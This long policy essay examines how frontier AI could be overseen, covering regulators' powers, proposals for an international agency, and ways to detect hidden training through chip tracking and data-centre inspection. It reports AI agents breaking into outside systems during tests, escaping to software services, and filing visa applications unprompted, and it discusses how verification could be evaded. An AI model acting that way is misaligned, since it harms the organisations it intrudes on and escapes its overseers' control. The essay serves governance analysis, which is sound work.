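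The largest contributors can also use money to influence an oversight body. Member states owe the IAEA and the OPCW fixed shares of their budgets, and the United States has usually owed between a fifth and a quarter. In 2002 it campaigned to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, accusing him of mismanagement. He said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have put inspectors there and weakened the case for war. Governments that feared the organisation would lose its American funding had a reason to support his removal. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

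Small contributors have much less leverage. One member of the IAEA's board couldn't vote on Iran in September 2026 because it hadn't paid its dues, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*.

A regulator can take money from the industry it oversees and stay independent if the companies don't control the funding. American nuclear companies pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs, but Congress sets its budget and the fees are compulsory, so a company that dislikes an inspector's report can't cut the inspector's funding. An evaluator that relies on a company to renew its contract is in a weaker position.

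### Shutting out countries that fail

Enforcement is the feature that Hoffman and colleagues linked to better results. States can enforce rules without war or UN sanctions by refusing to trade, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with non-members.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation regulators on their laws, staff, licensing and inspections. It can't ground airlines, but other governments can use its findings. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also assessed foreign regulators itself against ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. Mexico's airlines were under this restriction from May 2021 to September 2023, while their American competitors could expand.

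Thailand had to change more after ICAO auditors found serious faults in 2015. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and that year Thailand broke up its aviation department, separating the safety regulator from the body that ran its airports. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. The threat of lost business led Thailand to make much the same separation that Congress had imposed on the AEC.

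The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works in a similar way without a treaty. Officials from other countries assess whether a government has the right laws and whether they work. Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to a plan for fixing them go on a "grey list", and the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, go on a "black list". Banks then charge more to deal with listed countries or avoid them. A 2021 IMF working paper estimated that capital flowing into a country falls by an average of 7.6% of GDP after grey-listing. Some of those countries had other problems that would have deterred investors, so the true effect could be smaller.

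The pressure can fall on the wrong people, since banks may cut off charities or migrants sending money home when checking them costs more than the bank earns from them. A government can also pass a law to get off the list and then barely enforce it. The task force decides by consensus, and it is much easier to list a small country than one that other members depend on. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the task force suspended its membership but did not put it on either list.

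Robert Trager and colleagues proposed applying this approach to AI in their 2023 paper *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and an international organisation would certify the countries whose own oversight met them. Members would pass laws penalising uncertified countries, banning imports of goods made with AI from those countries and banning sales to them of the specialised chips and other inputs needed to build AI.

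The plan gives governments a commercial reason to join. Restricting chips is its most credible penalty, because few companies make the best ones. The import ban would be much harder to enforce, since a customs officer can't tell whether an AI system helped design a car. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would also be difficult to punish. If a certifier refused to certify the United States, it would be asking other governments to give up American software and chips, and China could respond to a ban with one of its own.

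Certification might also miss failures inside a respected regulator. The FAA was judging other countries' regulators during the years it failed to understand MCAS. An auditor who checked its laws, staff numbers and procedures would probably have been impressed. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to follow one real design through the system and ask each person what they knew.

The proposal also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues had good reason to exclude military AI, because few governments would let outsiders judge their military programmes. But a government could keep its certificate while moving its riskiest work into the defence ministry.

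## What can today's overseers of frontier AI see and stop?

In early December 2026, a company could train a frontier model and use it internally without a licence from any government. Officials in Brussels, California and Beijing could demand information about some models. Government testers in London and Washington could examine others if the developer agreed. Six American companies had promised the White House to hire auditors.

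| Overseer | Can it see models before release or in internal use? | Can it compel information? | Can it enter or test? | Can it halt work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Partly, but lawyers disagree about unreleased models | Yes, with fines | It can demand access to test a model | It can restrict or recall a model on the EU market |
| California, under SB 53 | It gets summaries of internal-use risks | Set reports, with fines | No | No |
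| New York, under the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Through developers' reports | Set reports, with fines | No | No |
| White House accord | Only through the companies' own teams and auditors | No | Only auditors the companies hire | No |
| US government testers | If the developer agrees | No | If the developer agrees | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees and Washington doesn't object | No | On the same terms | No |
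| China's internet regulator | Public services before launch, but not purely internal use | Yes | It can inspect public services | It can suspend a service |

### What Brussels can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 arithmetic operations, so officials can learn about a model before it is finished.

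Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. In the European Commission's published text of the Act, *Article 91* lets the Office request documents and information. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

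Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to request information as the foundation of the office's other powers, because officials need to know what a model can do to tell whether its developer is meeting its obligations. Officials can test the model themselves if the developer's answers are insufficient or the Commission's scientific panel issues an alert. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft of the detailed rules listed model weights and the computers that host a model among the things officials might request.

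Few people are available to do this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. By comparison, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's in-house approvers had about 45 staff for a single manufacturer. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office as a whole, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

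The Commission can keep a model away from European customers, but it has no clear power to stop the developer from training it or using it in California. Even a recall may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another one.

### Models that haven't reached the market

The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But the Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of advanced models have duties from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. A Commission official described a narrower scope in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the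 EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The difference matters most for internal deployment. On the broad reading, a company has to assess the risks of a model that only its own staff use, at least if it plans to sell the model later. On the narrow reading, it has no obligations to the EU until something gets out of the company, so oversight begins only after an accident. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product law, designed for products placed on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation. A court may eventually have to answer them.

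A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, but Meta hasn't signed, according to an earlier article by Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Signatories promise to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it.

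### Four months of questions

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal letters, each headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, and followed up on 6 November by asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

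Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, explained the second letter to reporters in Lisbon. She said developers had been sending in incident reports, but her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. ECO reported her remarks in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

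The companies' record of reporting incidents is mixed. European Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Soares reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a software distribution service.

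By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and penalised nobody, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. In November Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged Brussels to use its powers early, warned in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But there are reasons for caution, since Trump had already threatened the EU over a fine on Google, and a badly chosen first case could lead a court to adopt the narrow reading of the law.

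### Reports to California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

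The internal-use summaries give officials some information about models that nobody outside the company has used. But the developer writes them, and the office can't verify them by entering the building or testing the model. Also, with reports every three months, a risky episode that lasts two months has a one-in-three chance of starting and ending between two reports. Officials would then learn about it only from the company's later account, if at all.

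Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test of hacking ability and injured nobody, so a company's lawyers could plausibly argue that the law didn't require a report.

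The law also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't give the same protection to disclosures to outside evaluators, so it might have done little for the three researchers OpenAI fired, ostensibly over information they shared while working with evaluators. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

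New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It sets up an office inside the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. Illinois legislators have taken up the subject in SB 315, so developers may soon have to answer to more states. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a team to challenge state AI laws in court, so developers can't be sure how long these duties will last.

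### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do, create teams to run those controls, cooperate with independent auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

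The companies agreed dates for carrying out the accord at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company should have an internal team, an external auditor and an announced process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a committee of board members meet by then to review their compliance. It is too early to know whether they will meet these dates.

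The design resembles the auditing of big companies' accounts. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, knows that system well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission. In finance, however, executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and a public board inspects the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of either. Nothing announced so far would stop a company from replacing an auditor who asked awkward questions.

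The task force may eventually impose some binding requirements. On 9 October it said that developers must report security incidents. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but didn't specify how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report one, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Eight days later the task force was still considering a mandatory requirement, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations to Trump are due around the start of February 2027.

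In one case the task force looked at, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. Officials processed none of them, and the department's systems weren't compromised. California's definition almost certainly wouldn't cover such a case, but a good reporting rule would, because an agent that fills in forms it shouldn't could do real damage at a bank or a hospital.

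### Testing by permission

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, but it has no legal right to see them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements with developers.

In September 2026 the British institute lost some of its access. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first showing it to the institute, which it had never done before. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released more models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies". The institute's director told a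 parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had been able to see Mythos 5.1.

The US government then reversed its position and let American developers give the institute early access again, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and confirmed it the next day. When asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

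The IAEA can report a breach to its board when Iran shuts out nuclear inspectors, and other governments treat the refusal as a warning sign. The British institute had no breach to report when Anthropic left it out, because Anthropic had no obligation to include it. A decision by the company or another government can end such a tester's access, and the tester has nobody to appeal to. It also has a reason to avoid offending developers, whether or not it has ever softened a finding.

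Testing by permission does have advantages. It began without years of legislation, and it let the British institute become the best-funded government body that regularly tests powerful models. The EU has far stronger legal rights but has not yet shown it can use them. Britain would be better off with some legal rights to go with its expertise. Some British politicians have been pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for stricter rules.

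The episode also suggests that the US government has more power over AI than its laws indicate. Two leading companies reportedly complied with a mere request, and NDTV Profit also reports that the government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Officials can use this informal power quickly, and for trade policy as easily as for safety. But outsiders may not know when officials are using it or on what evidence.

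### China's rules

China regulates AI services for the public more tightly than the United States does. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can inspect the service, make the company explain its training data, and suspend the service if it breaks the rules.

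The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks. Most concern a model's output, such as text that incites subversion, discriminates against a group or reveals private information. A model could pass the assessment and still be very good at breaking into computers.

The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover the kind of internal testing that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese officials have many other ways to find out what a company is doing, so the published rules are a poor guide to what they know. Foreign governments have no right to learn what Chinese officials find.

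### Calls for an international agency

Several calls for more oversight came during the UN General Assembly's opening week in September 2026. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre recounts in *Statement* (2026). Finland, Norway and other states issued an appeal the same day, and more than 30 political leaders had endorsed it by late October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

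Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). The comparison is generous because the IAEA has agreements that let its inspectors into particular buildings. The proposed body would "enable verification", which could mean anything from sending inspectors to publishing a standard test. The appeal doesn't set the capability thresholds at which governments would meet, or give anyone the power to stop a project.

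The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland is firmer about companies. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. But it leaves open whether "deployment" includes a company's own use of a model, so it is unclear whether the tests would come early enough.

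Four days before the appeal, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, made the case in Time for international control of AI. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), they argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü's experience in Syria supports only part of this, since his inspectors couldn't get at the undeclared weapons while Assad was in power.

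An essay in IPS Journal goes further than the Finnish and Norwegian plan by proposing compulsory risk registers, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. It cites the OECD's anti-bribery convention as a model for that body. The convention's members approve assessments of one another by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block a critical report on itself. Its allies can still block the report, though, so majority voting, as on the IAEA's board, would be much safer.

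Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in an article summarised by PYMNTS, propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. Their plan is close to the certification plan that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, and shares its advantage of not needing Washington's or Beijing's consent. It would do little to control a model that a company never sells abroad.

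The toughest of these demands comes from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank. He wants every country to require companies to get one licence before developing an advanced system and another before releasing it. He would also make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt work on AI that improves itself. Unlike the other proposals, this would let overseers stop dangerous work before it begins. It would depend on the American and Chinese governments passing such laws.

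### The case against a new agency

Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He argues that slowing down could give Chinese companies an advantage, and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). On 29 September he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*), although the two had just agreed to hold regular talks about its risks.

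Law enforcement is poorly suited to preventing what went wrong in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during tests. Nobody at either company intended the break-ins, and in some cases the companies took weeks to notice them. Police are good at catching someone who has committed a crime, but they can't easily prevent an accident inside a laboratory they don't visit.

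Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a better argument at the Security Council: "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Detailed rules could easily become outdated. Both the EU and California use computing power to decide which models need the closest attention, and newer methods may produce dangerous models with less of it. But this is a stronger objection to fixed rules than to inspection, which helps officials understand a technology. IPS Journal proposes giving the new body enough experts and money to learn.

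China objects to slowing AI development because it worries about being kept behind the United States, which worries instead that a slowdown would let China catch up. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 claims an equal right for every country to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. Chinese developers can't freely buy the best American chips, so a slowdown agreed now might make their disadvantage permanent. Moscow had much the same objection to the Baruch Plan. Reliable verification could ease the American fear of being cheated, but it wouldn't resolve China's objection, which would probably require an offer of chips or access to the best models.

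The European Commission has no objection in principle to slowing down, but a spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal days later, so she evidently thinks an international body could add something.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, also prefers existing law. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He says prosecutors could already use laws against hacking, and he thinks prison sentences or fines in the billions would soon change how executives behave.

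He is right about the delay, since the biological weapons talks took nearly seven years and produced nothing. But prosecutors usually have to show that somebody intended a break-in, which is hard when an agent did it unprompted, and European law applies to work inside an American laboratory only if the broad reading of the AI Act holds. The Commission could test that reading by using Article 92 to examine one of the models involved in the 2026 break-ins. It would also learn whether a few dozen officials can evaluate a frontier model.

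## Could a hidden AI project be detected?

European officials can use Article 92 only on models they know about. If governments agreed to limit frontier AI, each would want to know whether another country or company was training a forbidden model in an undeclared building.

Most proposals for detecting a hidden project rely on tracking chips, because a finished model is only a file. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and use a great deal of electricity. Analysts commonly count chips in "H100-equivalents", which compare each chip's computing power with that of the H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres.

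Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus most on chips inspectors already know about. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous models falls.

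### Following new chips from the factory

The production of advanced AI chips is a good point to monitor because it depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record nearly every new chip before it was sold.

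Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each chip through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking machines go anywhere else, and a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop production. A large group of chips outside the system would itself be evidence of a violation, as with uranium mines in the 1946 plan.

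*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. If 1,000 of a million registered chips were missing, inspectors using the IAEA's sampling rule would have to check about 2,300 chips at random to have a 90% chance of discovering that at least one was gone. If only 16 were missing, they would have to check about 134,000. Tracking is therefore much better at preventing a large diversion than a small one.

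A chip-tracking system would need China's consent, because SMIC, one of the few companies able to make advanced chips, is Chinese. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant for frontier chips is too big and complicated to build secretly, though they considered only technical obstacles, not commercial or legal ones. Tracking also would not cover chips that companies have already sold.

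### Checking a declared data centre

Knowing where the chips are isn't enough to tell how they are being used, because a data centre that runs an existing model for customers may also be able to train a new one. Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, describe six layers of evidence, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews. Their working paper has not yet been formally peer reviewed.

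| Layer | What inspectors would get | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Samples of data to compare with the declared work | Needs research, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of the total work done | Needs research, and possibly millions of sensors |
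| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Admissions, or accounts that don't match | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the owner's help | Already in use |

A chip that records its own activity gives the most detail, but the record is worthless if the owner can tamper with it. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' figures.

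The sensor method resembles material accounting at a nuclear plant. The owner declares every job the chips ran. Inspectors rerun random pieces of those jobs on chips they trust, and use power readings to estimate the data centre's total work. Any work beyond the declared jobs is unaccounted for. As with plutonium, measurement error can hide small discrepancies. If the error were 2%, for example, a data centre with 100,000 chips could do 2,000 chips' worth of undeclared work within that margin.

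No developer will let a rival's inspectors copy its model. One solution is to test the model in a secure computer room where the inspectors supply and guard the machines and the developer controls everything that leaves. Only a short answer comes out, such as "pass" or "fail". This is close to the inspection in Coe and Vaynman's theory that reveals only whether a state is complying. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, but the trial used hardware features that Baker and colleagues expect a determined attacker could defeat.

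The three layers that rely on people are available sooner than the technical ones, and they make tampering with the technical ones riskier. There are many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed more than 1,200 to its Gemini models. But nobody knows how often interviews or whistleblower programmes would expose a violation if the staff were loyal.

When the checks leave too much doubt, inspectors could have the chips' power cut and make sure it stays off. An idle chip is much easier to verify than a busy one, so Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitored chips are a manageable problem, even with today's methods.

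### A million chips unaccounted for

Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. It traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, but the facilities it located held only about three million, or 15%. The search covered only sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so the rest were not necessarily hidden.

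Subtracting the 15.7 million leaves 4.5 million chips. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and others unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators could probably trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

The last step is a judgement. To get down to a million untraced chips, investigators would have to trace 78% of the remaining chips, the same share that Epoch traced of the whole stock, but the remaining owners are presumably harder to identify. If investigators traced only half, more than two million chips would be left.

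A hidden cluster built from chips with no known owner could contain roughly a million chips at most. The maximum is probably far smaller, since these chips must be scattered among many buyers, most of them innocent. A million H100s in one place would also need about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of power, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

The ceiling doesn't cover known companies. Epoch traced the 15.7 million chips to owners, not addresses, so a known company could have some of its chips in a building outsiders don't know about. The figure also doesn't show how many hidden clusters exist, if any.

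Even a small fraction of a million chips could do a lot. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Assuming that real training achieves 40% of this, the time needed is

time in seconds = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| H100s | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
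| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A hidden cluster would need tens of thousands of chips to train a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations within a few months.

### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. At that size, the cooling equipment looks out of proportion to the building. Smaller data centres use equipment that many ordinary buildings also have, so satellite images are much less reliable for finding them.

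The largest AI data centers are easy to study. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what commercial images show at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, including electrical substations, rows of backup generators and construction progress. In its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images didn't always match what companies had announced. But the images can't show which chips are inside or what they are running.

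The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for known data centres. It found all those above 10 MW and missed all four below. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better than a program using public images. But the owners of these data centres weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten wouldn't rule out an undiscovered site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner were hiding it, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to keep secret.

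Smaller sites are also far more numerous. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If inspectors screened 20,000 sites with a test that wrongly flagged 1% of sites with no hidden project, they would have about 200 false leads. By comparison, governments have never requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

If chip tracking worked, inspectors would mainly need to find the chips that were already hidden when an agreement began, because nobody could add to them. But the hidden chips would become more useful. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power a model needs to a third each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. A project large enough to show up in satellite images at the start could soon fit into an inconspicuous building.

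### Research on eight chips

An agreement could slow this trend by restricting research into better algorithms, but such research is even harder to find than a data centre. Scher cites Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which examines 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the original papers to estimate how much computing power each innovation had taken. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them.

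Eight H100 chips cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight in the world. Some important work has needed much less computing power. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used one machine with less than a tenth of the power of a single H100.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing power the innovations took to develop, because published papers tend to leave out failed experiments, and other teams often did the larger tests later. His study also excludes the secret methods of closed companies. But researchers with few chips would learn to use them more efficiently, so the minimum needed could be lower than the amount that was used. The hardware used for a typical innovation has been roughly doubling every year, and would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if that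 continued.

Engineers at AI companies report that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones, so a good result on eight chips doesn't prove that an idea will improve a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depended on the scale of training. A small hidden team might collect promising ideas without knowing which would work at scale. To find out, it would need bigger experiments, and then perhaps thousands of chips to train the model, which would make the project easier to detect.

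Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code used for training on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. A team that applied its secret research in a large declared data centre would risk exposing it. This is one of 28 measures he lists, which also include interviewing researchers, making companies register research plans in advance, and using AI to scan their code and report only possible violations. Checks on declared chips would not catch a team with a big enough secret data centre of its own.

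### When AI does the research

At present, a secret project also needs people with rare skills. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could help advance the frontier of AI, which is few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. He guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort spent on such research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative.

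AI companies are trying to automate this work. If they succeed, a secret project will still need chips but may need hardly any scientists. That would leave fewer people to interview, fewer experts conspicuously missing from their old jobs, and fewer potential whistleblowers. Grimes's figures suggest that a secret is much less likely to come out when fewer people know it. Baker and colleagues point out that people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centre, but an electrician may not know what the chips are for.

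Automation could make declared sites easier to check. Monitoring everything an AI system writes raises fewer objections than monitoring everything a scientist writes, and companies already screen their models' work for other kinds of misuse. But such screening works only on monitored chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest part of the problem.

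Interviews and whistleblower programmes are ready now but will become less effective as AI replaces researchers. The technical methods that might make up for this still need years of work.

### The 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these ideas in the most detailed proposal so far. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Artificial superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft agreement would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

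| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a monitored facility |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Restricted, with the most dangerous work banned |
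| Running existing models, or building narrow ones such as for self-driving cars | Allowed within the limits above |

The United States and China would form the first council in charge of the agreement, and other powerful states could join it later. At first, inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, and each government could also use its own intelligence agencies. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger action to disrupt the project.

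The draft's limits are very strict. It would ban training from a tenth of the level at which developers must notify the European Commission, and DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, used about four times the computing power the draft would allow. Three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms will have improved by the time the draft is signed, so the same computing power will produce a more capable model.

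The limit of 16 chips fits the ban on training quite well, because 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. It is harder to enforce, because satellites can reliably find only clusters about 600 times larger than the limit, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned training run in a month. The draft therefore also relies on sales records, electricity use, challenge inspections and informants. These measures would probably be enough to make most companies comply, but Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict whether they would stop a covert project backed by a state.

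### Privacy, cost and politics

The draft would let governments monitor data centres, keep track of researchers and ban some lines of scientific work. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think the alternative is worse, because without an agreement between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strong only for someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon and thinks its makers could control it, and the four authors doubt that they could. The risk of abuse is more immediate, since the police could misuse a list of AI researchers as soon as it existed.

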